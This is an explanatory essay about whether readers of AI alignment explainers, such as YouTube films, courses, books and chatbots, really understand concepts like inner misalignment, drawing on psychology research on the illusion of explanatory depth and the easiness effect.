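# The illusion of understanding in readers of AI alignment explainers

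## What alignment explainers are and what understanding them would require

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It began in a small research community and now reaches a much larger public, mostly through explainers. These are texts, videos, course readings and chatbot answers that present alignment ideas to people without a technical background in them. A newcomer can learn the field's vocabulary from an explainer in an afternoon. It is harder to tell whether the newcomer also understands the ideas behind the vocabulary, and the newcomer may be the worst placed to judge. People have an illusion of understanding when they believe they understand something but cannot do what that understanding would allow.

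### Four kinds of explainer

Video explainers draw some of the largest audiences. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs AI in Context, a YouTube channel that makes long, documentary-style films about the risks of advanced AI. By the channel's own count, its first film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, has more than 10 million views and its second more than 3 million. An older channel, Robert Miles AI Safety, covers the technical ideas in more depth for a smaller audience. It had 145,000 subscribers in March 2024, according to the notes to a podcast interview with its host, *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles (YouTube host)* (2024), which list inner misalignment and instrumental convergence among the channel's topics.

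Miles also started AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site. *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the team's announcement, describes it as an interactive FAQ about existential risk from AI. Visitors read short written answers or ask the site's chatbot their own questions. The chatbot searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts, passes the relevant snippets to a language model and displays the model's summary with links to the sources. The site's page *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot will sometimes make things up. Traffic around the time of the launch was modest. A team member reported 15,000 unique visitors in 30 days on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, but added that the figure was not a good guide to longer-term traffic.

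Courses take more time. BlueDot Impact grew out of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021 and ran its first AI safety course, for 400 participants, the following year. According to its *About us* page, it has now trained more than 10,000 people across AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Its page for the *Technical AI Safety* course describes the organisation's courses as "the main entry point into the AI safety field". Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, an archived syllabus for such a course from before 2023, sets out eight weeks of readings followed by a project. Groups of four to six people met with a facilitator for an hour and a half each week, and participants needed no background in machine learning.

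The best-known recent book for general readers is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing figures in the field, argue that superhuman AI would wipe out humanity. Its website has further answers to questions a sceptical reader might raise, such as *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* 80,000 Hours has since adapted the book's fictional scenario into a film, so a newcomer can meet the same argument in all three forms.

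These figures count different things (views, visitors, people who took a course), so they do not rank the four kinds. None of them is evidence of learning. Even *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which tries to put the videos on a common scale, proposes quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar, which measures attention.

### The machine learning a reader needs

Alignment explainers rely on a few ideas from machine learning, and most of the problems discussed later come from confusing one of them with another.

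Developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour as rules. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The network attempts a task many times, and after each round of attempts a procedure shifts the values in the direction that would have improved the score. In reinforcement learning, the branch of the field where alignment writers get much of their vocabulary, the score is called the reward, and the formula that computes it is the reward function. When nobody can write down a formula for what they want, people can compare or rate the system's outputs, and developers use this feedback in place of a formula. Training produces a policy, a learned rule that takes in a situation and outputs an action.

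The reward and the policy are separate, which Ngo illustrates with the computer game StarCraft. The reward function changes the policy between games, based on how well it has played, but the policy does not use the reward function during a game. So whatever guides the policy internally need not match the reward exactly, as long as it produced good scores during training.

Suppose a company trains a robot vacuum cleaner only in flats where dust gathers along the walls, and rewards it for every gram it picks up. A policy that heads for dust and a policy that follows walls would earn nearly the same reward in those flats, so the company would have little reason to prefer one to the other based on the scores alone. In a workshop with sawdust in the middle of the floor, the first policy would head for the sawdust and the second would keep following the walls. Writers use the phrase "behaviour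 outside the training data" for what a system does in a situation that differs from the ones it learned on, where its good performance in the old situations does not show what it will do.

Outer misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system's designers want and the objective or feedback they use in training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues. A third central term in the field, instrumental convergence, refers to the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running and gaining resources.

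### Four things "understanding" can mean

A reader of the last paragraph can already define inner misalignment. Being able to define a term is one sense of understanding it, and there are at least three others. These senses are easier to tell apart with an uncontroversial example, such as the fact that water boils at a lower temperature up a mountain.

The least demanding ability is to repeat a definition. For example, the boiling point of a liquid is the temperature at which its vapour pressure equals the pressure around it. Someone who doesn't know what vapour pressure is can learn that sentence in a minute.

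Explaining the mechanism takes more. Molecules are always escaping from water as vapour, and they escape faster as the water gets hotter. A bubble of vapour inside the water can survive only if it pushes outwards as hard as the atmosphere pushes in through the water. At 3,000 metres there is less air overhead, so the pressure is lower and bubbles can survive at about 90 °C instead of the 100 °C needed at sea level. Someone who can explain this can also say what would happen if one part of the mechanism changed.

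Understanding also requires applying the idea to a case that looks different, which psychologists call transfer. A pressure cooker looks nothing like a mountain, but the same idea explains why it softens beans so quickly. The sealed lid raises the pressure, so the water reaches a higher temperature before it boils and the beans cook faster. A person may know the mountain example by heart and never connect it with the pressure cooker.

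The last requirement is knowing what kind of claim one has learned and what supports it. The sentence about vapour pressure is a definition, so no measurement could refute it. The claim that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres is an experimental finding, which anyone can check with a thermometer at that altitude. The Clausius-Clapeyron equation, which relates vapour pressure to temperature, is close to a theorem because it follows from the laws of thermodynamics, although its usual textbook form also needs some simplifying assumptions about the vapour. The claim that tea brewed on a high summit must be weak is the conclusion of an argument. That argument also assumes that tea leaves need water near 100 °C, so a person could accept all the earlier claims and still dispute the conclusion.

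People don't acquire these abilities in a fixed order. A cook in the Andes may allow extra time for potatoes and use a pressure cooker well without being able to say anything about vapour, while a historian of science may know exactly who measured what but be unable to explain the bubbles. A test of one ability is therefore weak evidence about the others. A test that asks only for definitions is the weakest, because the explainer has just supplied them.

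The last of the four matters unusually much in alignment, because its explainers present all these sorts of claim side by side. The readings for Ngo's week on goals and misalignment included a philosophical argument by Nick Bostrom, experiments on trained agents by Langosco and colleagues and, as optional reading, a mathematical proof by Turner and colleagues. All three concern how an AI system might end up with the wrong goals, but they differ greatly in what would count against them. A newcomer who remembers only the conclusions no longer has a record of that difference.

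### Guessing the teacher's password

People in the alignment community described the gap between words and understanding long before there were films and courses about alignment. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), Yudkowsky, later co-author of the book described above, wrote about school physics and his own childhood. At nine he read popular books by the physicist Richard Feynman and was proud to know that light, sound and matter were all waves. Years later he met the wave equation in Feynman's lectures for undergraduates. He could follow the derivation line by line but did not see why the equation had to be true. He thought about it on and off for three days until it became obvious. He realised only then that as a child he had had no idea what a physicist meant by "wave".

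The essay's other example is a classroom puzzle. A metal plate stands next to a radiator, and its far side feels warmer than its near side. The teacher asks why, and a student who has heard the phrase "heat conduction" all term answers, "Because of heat conduction?" But conduction would make the near side warmer. The teacher had turned the plate round, as Yudkowsky explained in his previous essay. The student has no expectation about the plate and is only guessing which phrase will earn a mark. Yudkowsky calls such a phrase a password.

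His test for something better is whether an idea controls what a person expects to observe. The diffusion equation describes how heat flows, and a student passes the test by using it to predict the next thermometer reading, but not by merely picturing its symbols. A student with the much cruder idea that heat is a thing that flows also passes if she holds a match to the plate to see where the heat goes, because her idea is connected to experience. In the terms used here, the test covers mechanism and application. It covers the status of a claim only indirectly, since a student could predict every reading correctly without knowing whether the equation came from a proof or an experiment.

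The test is also harder to run in alignment than in physics. *What is this site about?*, a page on AISafety.info, defines the site's subject as dangers from future, highly advanced systems rather than those that exist today. Researchers can train small agents and watch them misbehave, and existing systems also supply evidence, but a reader with a wrong idea about machines that nobody has built cannot correct it by testing one, as the physics student could with a thermometer.

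Readers objected to the essay as soon as it appeared, and the main objection is a good one. Yudkowsky had used a nonsense word (first "arglebargle", later "wakalixes") to show how empty a password can be. A commenter he addresses as Constant replied that learning "light is arglebargle" might be perfectly innocent. Children copy words before they know what the words mean, and the teacher might next say what else is arglebargle, so the pupil needs to remember the first example until then. Constant compared a half-taught pupil to an unfinished office building, which is useless for most of its construction but is a mistake only if the builders abandon it. Another commenter, who taught children, described deliberately teaching photosynthesis this way, with the definition one year and the anatomy of the leaf in the next year's textbook.

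Yudkowsky agreed that people learn language this way but denied that this made it harmless, because the student stores the phrase as knowledge rather than as a hint about how other people use a word, and it feels like any other knowledge. Constant replied that people who do not yet understand can hardly be expected to notice that they don't, so the responsibility falls on teachers and tests. He said he found it hard to see the gaps in his own knowledge until something tested it.

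By this stage the two disagreed less than their tone suggests. Both thought that a learner can hold an empty phrase without knowing it is empty, but they still differed over how much to blame the phrase itself. Constant's defence holds as long as another lesson follows. In a course, one follows the next week, with a facilitator and a discussion group, but a YouTube film may be the only thing its viewer ever sees on the subject.

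Another commenter objected to the example itself. Yudkowsky had never seen an arglebargle, but by age nine he had surely seen waves on water and could tell them from a current. Some of what he had noticed about them is also true of light, so on this view "light is waves" gave him a rough and partly correct picture, not just a password. The same may be true of the many analogies in alignment explainers. AISafety.info's answer to *What is inner alignment?*, for example, compares training to natural selection. A reader who knows a little about evolution learns something from that comparison, though possibly less than they think.

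The essay and the comments contain recollection and argument but no data, and one man's memory of being nine cannot show how common the error is. They are useful because they help make the suspicion precise enough to test.

### The hypothesis

Alignment explainers may leave readers able to repeat a definition and feeling that they have the other three abilities too. The AISafety.info answer shows how this could happen. Its first sentence plainly defines inner alignment as making sure an AI ends up pursuing the goal its makers optimised it for. The next few sentences introduce stochastic gradient descent, base optimisers, mesa-optimisers and mesa-objectives. Most newcomers could repeat the first sentence the next day. It is an open question how many could use the rest to classify a new example, and how many believe they could.

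The hypothesis would be wrong if readers can explain and apply what they have read, because then they have understood it. It would also be wrong if they cannot and know it. A viewer who finishes a film thinking "there is something called inner misalignment, and I should find out what it is" has learned a word in the way that Constant defended. Evidence for the illusion therefore has to measure, in the same person, both what they believe they can do and what they can do, and view counts and course completions measure neither.

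The answer probably differs between kinds of explainer. Ngo asked participants to invent an experiment that would demonstrate an agent learning the wrong goal, which is hard to do if they know only a definition. Viewers can finish a video without attempting any task like this.

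## Why people overrate how well they can explain something

In a 2002 study, Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood various everyday devices, write out how a few of the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. People gave lower ratings the second time. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people had started out too confident, and they named this error the illusion of explanatory depth.

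### The procedure and the size of the effect

Gaviria and Corredor (2024) describe the original procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to Project Syndicate's *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 7 meant a perfectly detailed mental blueprint, and a 1 meant a vague image with almost no sense of the mechanism. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step explanation with a causal chain connecting the steps. Next they answered a question that required understanding the mechanism. For a flushing toilet, the question might be what happens if the float sticks at the top of the cistern. They then read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again on the same scale.

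Answering a question about how something works and reading an expert's account of it can reveal mistakes that writing an explanation alone would miss. Someone who is confident in a wrong theory of how a toilet works could write a page about it and become more confident. Even so, many later researchers have dropped both steps and kept only the written explanation, with people rating their understanding before and after it.

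Gaviria and Corredor put the fall in ratings at a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, which other researchers calculated from Rozenblit and Keil's second and third studies. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a normal curve, about 69% of the first ratings would be above the average second rating, compared with 50% if the average had not changed. This is a moderate effect, and the two sets of ratings still overlap a good deal.

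Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of facts (national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plots of films) less than their understanding of mechanisms. After testing, self-ratings fell far less for capitals than for devices, according to extracts from the original article in Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding*. The extracts also show that warning people of the test in advance reduced the fall for devices but did not remove it. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) found a similar pattern in children between kindergarten and fourth grade, who overrated their grasp of mechanical devices but not of procedures. General vanity should have produced the same fall for every kind of knowledge, so something about explanation in particular seems to mislead people.

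### Taking function for mechanism

One suggestion is that people mistake knowing what a thing does for knowing how it does it. Most people know that a zip joins two pieces of fabric when the slider goes up, but few could explain how the slider forces the teeth together or why they stay together. The question "How does this work?" can be about either kind of knowledge. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, point out that a person who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

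The same ambiguity supports an objection to the original experiments. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, argued that unclear instructions may lead people to rate their grasp of function at first, and their grasp of mechanism only after they have had to write about it. On this view, they answer two different questions and don't misjudge their own knowledge either time. But Rozenblit and Keil's participants had seen examples of deep mechanistic understanding before they rated anything. If they still rated their grasp of function, they were judging the wrong thing despite the instructions, which is itself an error about their own knowledge.

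Several findings that Zemla and Corral review suggest that people confuse knowing what something does with knowing how it works. People gave lower and more stable ratings of their understanding when asked how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work than when asked just how a ballpoint pen works. In a study of political policies, people lowered their ratings after explaining how a policy would produce its effects, but not after listing reasons for it. This confusion cannot fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for tides and earthquakes, which have no function. The illusion was slightly larger for devices, though the difference just missed statistical significance, and they called the confusion a small factor.

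Zemla and Corral tested the idea more directly. In their first experiment, 329 undergraduates looked at photographs of 41 devices and rated how well they understood each one. One group saw the devices whole, and the other saw them with their parts exposed, such as a car with its bonnet up or a stapler in six pieces. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts. The whole version had the higher average for every device except a spray bottle, for which the choice of picture made almost no difference.

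A dismantled stapler may look more complicated than an intact one, which would lower ratings without any confusion between function and mechanism. The second experiment partly addresses this concern because it used no pictures. Participants took a true-or-false test about either mechanisms or functions, without learning their scores, and those tested on mechanisms rated their understanding of devices lower than those tested on functions. Neither experiment asked anyone to explain a device, so they cannot show which group judged itself more accurately. They do show that a reminder of mechanism is enough to lower ratings by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

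Functional knowledge is often all a person needs. A cyclist can ride, notice a loose chain and find out how to fix it without being able to draw the frame correctly, which many people, including experts, cannot do. The mistake is to treat being able to use something as evidence of understanding how it works. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, an experimental study of learners, describes the same mistake in physics, where people assume that because they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

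### Borrowed knowledge and lack of practice

People also seem to mistake knowledge they could easily get for knowledge they already have. In experiments that Zemla and Corral summarise, participants believed they understood a phenomenon better when they heard that scientists understood it, although they had learned nothing about how it worked. Access to the internet also leads people to rate their understanding higher.

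People may borrow confidence from objects in the same way as from experts. With a bicycle in front of them, they can often work out how the pedals move the chain, and they may mistake this for something they already knew. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more visible than hidden parts. But these devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may have given higher ratings because the devices are simpler. When Zemla and Corral kept the device the same and changed only the photograph, exposing the parts lowered ratings. The evidence that people borrow confidence from visible parts is therefore weaker than the evidence that they borrow it from experts and search engines.

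People also get very little practice at explaining. They retell films and cook from memory, so they can judge how well they know a plot or a recipe from how those attempts went, but they are hardly ever asked to explain how a zip works. Rozenblit and Keil proposed this lack of practice as one source of the error, and Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, traced the illusion more generally to properties that set explanatory knowledge apart from other kinds. Lack of practice also explains why warning people of a test helps, since a person who expects to write an explanation may try one silently before giving a rating.

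People can also overrate their understanding of a subject they once knew well. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) compared how people judged their understanding of everyday topics with how they judged their understanding of the subject they had studied at university. More educated people judged their understanding of everyday topics accurately, and better than less educated people did. But they overrated their understanding of their own subject, apparently because they did not realise how much detail they had forgotten.

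### Memory and mental effort

If the first rating is a quick guess from whatever cues come to mind, people with less attention to spare should guess worse. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 262 college students and analysed the data from 255 of them. The students rated and explained their understanding of events in their country's history. Some got topics that people think they ought to be able to explain, and others got topics with less social pressure attached. While making the first ratings, some students also had to remember patterns of dots and syllables, under time pressure.

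Contrary to the main predictions, neither extra mental load nor the social desirability of the topic directly increased the illusion, although the same researchers had found an effect of social desirability in earlier studies. Further analysis showed an indirect link with mental load. Students under heavy load did worse on the memory tasks, and those who did worse on these tasks showed a larger illusion. Students who reasoned more analytically, as measured by puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, showed a smaller one. In a typical puzzle, from a version of the test that Zemla and Corral used, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people answer that the crackers cost 50 cents, but they cost 25.

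Gaviria and Corredor describe the memory finding as exploratory, so it should be tested on a new sample before anyone relies on it. Students who took less care throughout the session might have both forgotten more dots and given more generous first ratings, in which case memory would not explain the ratings. The finding about analytical reasoning has better support because it agrees with other researchers' earlier study of commercial products.

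### What the fall in ratings measures

In a series of preregistered experiments, Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that people who had tried to explain one thing went on to report knowing less about unrelated things. For example, after struggling to explain how a zip works, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood how snow forms. This does not fit the usual interpretation, which is that a person tries to explain a zip, discovers a gap and corrects the rating for zips. Writing about zips would be unlikely to reveal a gap in someone's knowledge of snow.

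People who have done badly at one task may rate themselves lower on everything simply because failure is discouraging. Or failing to explain a zip may have taught them, reasonably, to trust their feeling of understanding less in general. The attempt may also have taught them what a real explanation demands, so that they now require more for a rating of 5. In the last two cases, the first ratings were too generous, for snow as well as zips, and the illusion is real. If people were merely discouraged, the second ratings could be as wrong as the first.

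The fall in ratings alone is not enough to decide between these possibilities. It helps to compare the fall for an item people have explained with the fall for one they have not, since any extra fall must be specific to the explained item. It helps more to have someone else score the explanations. If people who explain a zip well lower their ratings as much as people who explain it badly, they have lost confidence without gaining insight. Mills and Keil had adults rate the children's explanations, and the bicycle drawings also test knowledge without relying on self-reports. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the illusion as a mood, but a teacher cannot tell from a lower second rating which gap a student has found, or whether the student has found one.

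Regression to the mean is a different kind of rival, because it requires no change in the person. Suppose each rating is a stable opinion plus some random variation. People who rate their understanding of zips at 6 will on average have had some upward luck, so their next rating will tend to be lower even if they do nothing in between. If the average rating is 4, the spread stays the same and the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.6, then the expected second rating is

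4 + 0.6 × (6 − 4) = 5.2.

By the same formula, ratings from people who first gave a 2 should rise to 2.8. The rises and falls cancel across the whole group, so the average stays at 4.

If researchers choose the items without looking at the first ratings, regression to the mean cannot explain why people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. It can produce a similar drop if researchers ask people to explain whatever they rated highest, or report only the drop among the most confident people. Asking for ratings twice doesn't explain the drop either, at least for policies, since people who listed reasons between the two ratings did not lower them significantly.

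Statistical artifacts are a greater concern in studies that compare confidence with test scores. Psychologists have long reported a "hard-easy effect", in which people are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that researchers had paid too little attention to regression and to the ends of the scale, where errors can go in only one direction. Their review of studies with two-choice general-knowledge questions found very little support for a bias in how people process information. Their criticism applies to any claim that the readers who know least overrate themselves most, though not directly to the fall in ratings for devices.

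### When an incomplete explanation becomes an illusion

Rozenblit and Keil's participants were not experts in zips, but philosophers and psychologists have suspected for some time that experts may also overrate how well they can explain things. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009), a philosophical paper, used Keil's experiments to argue that scientists may be subject to the same error. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) called laypeople's explanations coarse and full of gaps, and thought that professional scientists might not be so different.

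In April 2026, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil made the argument much broader in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, claiming that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do. In one of their examples, someone asked Isaac Newton in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable. He calculated the answer correctly, but then gave a verbal explanation that would have produced wrong answers if the problem had been slightly different.

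They also argue that scientists misread even simple statistics, using Canadian family sizes from the 1970s as an example. French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97), yet they had fewer in Canada as a whole (1.85 against 1.95). The figures are consistent because 85.3% of the French-speaking families lived in Quebec, where both groups had smaller families. A reader who saw only the national figures might invent a cultural explanation for a difference that comes from where people lived.

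In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, a reply published that September, Heck (2026) agreed that no scientific explanation is complete but objected to the word "illusion". If the word applies to every incomplete explanation, it applies to all of science and no longer identifies a mistake. Heck would reserve it for cases such as scientists who ignore evidence against their explanation or do not realise how limited its scope is. To find such cases, he recommended that scientists state a theory as a formal model, which makes its assumptions explicit and its predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, and that they write down their predictions before seeing the data, so that they cannot quietly adjust them afterwards.

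Heck is right that an illusion of understanding requires a mistaken belief as well as a gap in understanding. Shiffrin and colleagues come close to conceding this when they define the illusion as scientists believing they understand more than they do. How often scientists make that mistake is still in dispute. Shiffrin and colleagues' essay offers historical cases and their experience of colleagues who misunderstand regression, but no measurement. Some of its examples even suggest that some people avoid the mistake. Engineers who design aircraft wings with mathematical models admit that they cannot fully explain why the models work, and Shiffrin and colleagues say it is less clear whether such people believe they understand fully. An engineer who knows a model's limits and tests the wing in a wind tunnel is not under an illusion, even though their explanation is incomplete.

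Keil (2006), in *Explanation and Understanding*, called explanations necessarily incomplete, often dramatically so in laypeople. One can always ask a further question about molecules or atoms. A person has an illusion of understanding only when they overestimate how complete their understanding is. This matters most when they are about to use the idea for something that understanding cannot yet support.

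### What to expect with alignment concepts

None of these experiments used alignment concepts, so the claims here are inferred from results on zips, policies and historical events. The main reason to expect a large illusion is that inner misalignment and instrumental convergence are causal ideas, and people overrate their grasp of explanations more than their knowledge of facts. Readers may judge fairly well whether they know what "inner misalignment" means, which is something like knowing a fact, but they are more likely to overrate how well they understand how training could produce a system with the wrong goal.

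The abstractness of alignment ideas could make readers either more or less confident that they can explain them. "The AI learns the wrong goal" describes the outcome but not the process, as "it joins the fabric" does for a zip, and a reader can mistake knowing the outcome for understanding the process. But a robot vacuum cleaner's policy is a great many adjusted numbers, and a reader who pictures those instead of a machine with a wish may feel less sure, like the students who saw the stapler in pieces. Unfamiliar technical terms could also keep readers' first ratings of their understanding low, at least until an explainer makes the terms familiar.

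Readers cannot test their ideas on AI systems that nobody has built, so events will seldom correct their mistakes. This does not necessarily make the illusion of understanding larger at first, but it should make it last longer.

Readers can borrow confidence from experts, so they should rate their own understanding higher when an explainer presents researchers as having worked the subject out, and lower when it shows researchers disagreeing. Readers may overrate their understanding of alignment even though the field is young, because *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field* found the illusion for mental disorders, which society as a whole understands poorly.

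Strong feelings probably make people overrate themselves more. Fisher and Keil, in *The Illusion of Argument Justification*, asked people to rate how well they could justify a position, write out the argument, and then rate themselves again. The more people cared about an issue, the more they had overrated how well they could argue for their side. Explainers about AI risk often try to make people care, so a viewer who is alarmed or annoyed by a film may be especially bad at judging how well they could defend their view of instrumental convergence.

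## How easy prose, video and chatbots raise confidence

People who overrate their grasp of zips have usually learned about them from everyday life rather than from an explanation. Someone who has just finished an alignment explainer has new information, so they should feel more confident than before. They have an illusion of understanding only if their confidence rises more than the information warrants. Psychologists have mostly studied this by giving people the same scientific content in an easier and a harder form. Lay readers given the easier form tend to believe the content more and feel more confident judging it themselves, which researchers call the easiness effect.

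### Two routes from ease to confidence

*Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which non-experts read short texts that argued for causal claims about medical issues. One version used many technical terms and the other used familiar words, but both dealt with the same complex issue. People who read the version with familiar words agreed more with the claims, trusted their own judgment of them more and felt less need to consult an expert.

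Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two ways an easy text could produce this confidence. In one, readers may infer from a simple text that the subject is simple too, and that they therefore know enough to judge it. But a text can be easy because the writer left out the difficult parts. A reader who easily understood the example of the robot vacuum cleaner that follows walls might decide that it is just as easy to work out what goal a large AI system has learned.

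Readers may also respond to the feeling of ease itself, which psychologists call fluency. Familiar ideas take little effort to process, so people may treat low effort as a sign that they already know an idea, or that it is true. This doesn't depend on their opinion of the subject, so a reader who knows that alignment is difficult could still finish an easy paragraph feeling that they have mastered that part of it.

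Readers may be confident because they think the subject is simple or because an easy text feels familiar. Warning them that the subject is complex should help separate these explanations, since it should correct that belief but need not make the text feel less familiar. Salzmann and colleagues report that such a warning only partly reduced the easiness effect. Fluency may account for the rest, or readers may have accepted the warning without applying it to themselves.

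Easy prose doesn't affect every reader the same way. Scharrer and colleagues gave easy and difficult texts to 43 students who were already convinced that humans are changing the climate. Ease affected the students' judgments only when the text agreed with them, perhaps because reading a text that contradicted them reminded them how little they knew about the subject. The study was small and covered only one topic. If the same is true of alignment, a clear explainer about AI risk would raise confidence mainly among readers who were already worried.

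### Plain and technical animations

Until recently, researchers had shown the easiness effect only with written texts. Salzmann and colleagues looked for it in video, using 179 university students who were not studying psychology. Each student watched four animations of about two minutes, each summarising a study in social or political psychology. One group heard a narrator read the plain-language summary that the study's researchers had written for lay readers. The other group heard the scientific abstract, accompanied by more technical pictures.

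Before the animations, 77 of the students watched a four-and-a-half-minute animated debiasing video that explained the easiness effect, its causes and the harm it can do, and suggested ways to resist it.

After each summary, the students rated how far they agreed with several statements, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally). They found the plain versions easier to understand, with an average of 5.68 against 5.13, so the simplification had worked. Three other ratings measured the easiness effect:

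| Statement | Plain version | Scientific version | With debiasing video | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary is trustworthy | 5.16 | 4.56 | 4.75 | 4.90 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is true | 3.52 | 3.11 | 3.26 | 3.33 |
| I can make a decision without further information | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.99 | 3.03 |

The plain versions significantly raised trust in the summary, by roughly 0.6 standard deviations, and students' confidence that they could evaluate the study, by roughly 0.3. Students' willingness to decide without further information did not differ significantly between the versions.

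The debiasing video did not significantly change any of the three ratings, and it worked no better for the plain versions than for the scientific ones. Salzmann and colleagues note that the students watched it at home, perhaps without much attention, and that videos that have reduced other biases were much longer, often around 30 minutes, and included everyday scenarios or exercises. The experiment had enough participants to detect a medium-sized benefit but could have missed a small one. Still, people showed the easiness effect even though they had just heard about it, which is a poor sign for any explainer that relies on a short note about overconfidence.

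Students' trust in the source rose more than their confidence in their own ability to evaluate the study. That confidence is closer to the illusion of understanding, and it rose by only 0.41 of a point. Even after the plain versions, it averaged 3.52, below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical student did not claim to be able to judge the research. Students who saw the plain versions were also about as keen as the others to watch more on the topic or get the full paper. If ease had persuaded them that they already knew enough, their interest should have dropped.

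### A wrong explanation that felt just as clear

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* measured both belief and knowledge, whereas Salzmann and colleagues did not test what their students had learned. Christoph Kulgemeyer and Jörg Wittwer ran this experiment with 149 first-year students training to be primary school teachers, most of whom had taken no physics in their last three years at school. The two researchers had noticed that some popular physics videos teach well-known mistakes. A German YouTube channel, for example, had told viewers that a car has "a lot of force" in a video with nearly 600,000 views and about 49 likes for every dislike.

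Kulgemeyer and Wittwer made two videos about force, each just over two minutes long, with the same narrator, animations and example. In the correct video, force makes objects accelerate, and friction slows a golf ball down. In the other, force is something a moving object contains, and the golf ball stops when its force runs out. This is wrong but matches everyday experience, since a bicycle stops when its rider stops pedalling.

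The students then took a test of nine questions, each with two correct answers and two that fitted the misconception. They also rated, from 1 (strongest belief) to 5 (weakest), ten statements about the video and their own understanding, such as "I understand what force means in physics".

Students who saw the correct video raised their score for correct answers from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1. Those who saw the wrong video raised theirs only from 0.48 to 0.50, but their score for answers that fitted the misconception rose from 0.34 to 0.65. Belief in their own understanding was almost the same in both groups, at 1.71 after the correct video and 1.66 after the wrong one.

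Kulgemeyer and Wittwer predicted that the wrong video would produce the stronger belief because it fits everyday experience so well, but it did not. Both groups were near the confident end of the scale, which left little room for one to exceed the other. They rated their understanding only after watching, so the experiment could not measure how much either video had raised their ratings. The students also knew that the video was part of a study, which may have made them trust it more.

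The experiment does show that people can feel they have understood a wrong explanation as strongly as a right one. The students who saw the wrong video had followed it, as their answers show, and were wrong about force because they had learned what the narrator told them. A reader whose explainer confuses inner with outer misalignment could be in the same position, and rereading the explainer until it felt clear would not help.

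Even a correct video can leave people poor judges of their own understanding. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) showed trainee teachers a correct seven-and-a-half-minute video about energy. Among those who only watched the video, belief in their own understanding had a correlation of just 0.21 with their score on a test of the concept, where 0 would mean no such relationship and 1 would mean that belief rose exactly in line with score.

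Part of the reason the correlation was so low is that neither measure was very precise. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, which were 0.68 for the test and 0.78 for the belief ratings:

0.21 ÷ √(0.68 × 0.78) ≈ 0.29.

This is still weak, but some of the ratings were about how good the video was, and there is little reason to expect students who knew more about energy to like the video more.

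Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer also found that the lowest-scoring students overrated themselves most, while the highest-scoring students slightly underrated themselves. This pattern may partly reflect regression to the mean, which can make the lowest scorers look overconfident. Juslin and colleagues made this criticism of confidence research. The comparison also depends on putting students' agreement with statements and their test scores on a common scale, and nobody knows what level of agreement should correspond to a test score of 0.5.

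### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can produce an explanation in easy prose whenever a reader asks a question. In *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov and Felmer (2025) tested whether this increases the illusion of explanatory depth. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zips work, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group put the questions to a customised version of ChatGPT, which returned explanations that the researchers had prepared in advance with a ChatGPT model. Another group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing their source, and a control group read nothing.

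The students then rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated it. Ratings fell most in the chatbot group, by 0.54 of a point more than among students who had read the same texts directly and 0.90 of a point more than in the control group. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding*, which appears to report the same experiment, adds that the chatbot group wrote less accurate explanations than the direct readers. This finding rests on human scoring and automatic measures of length, variety of vocabulary and similarity of meaning.

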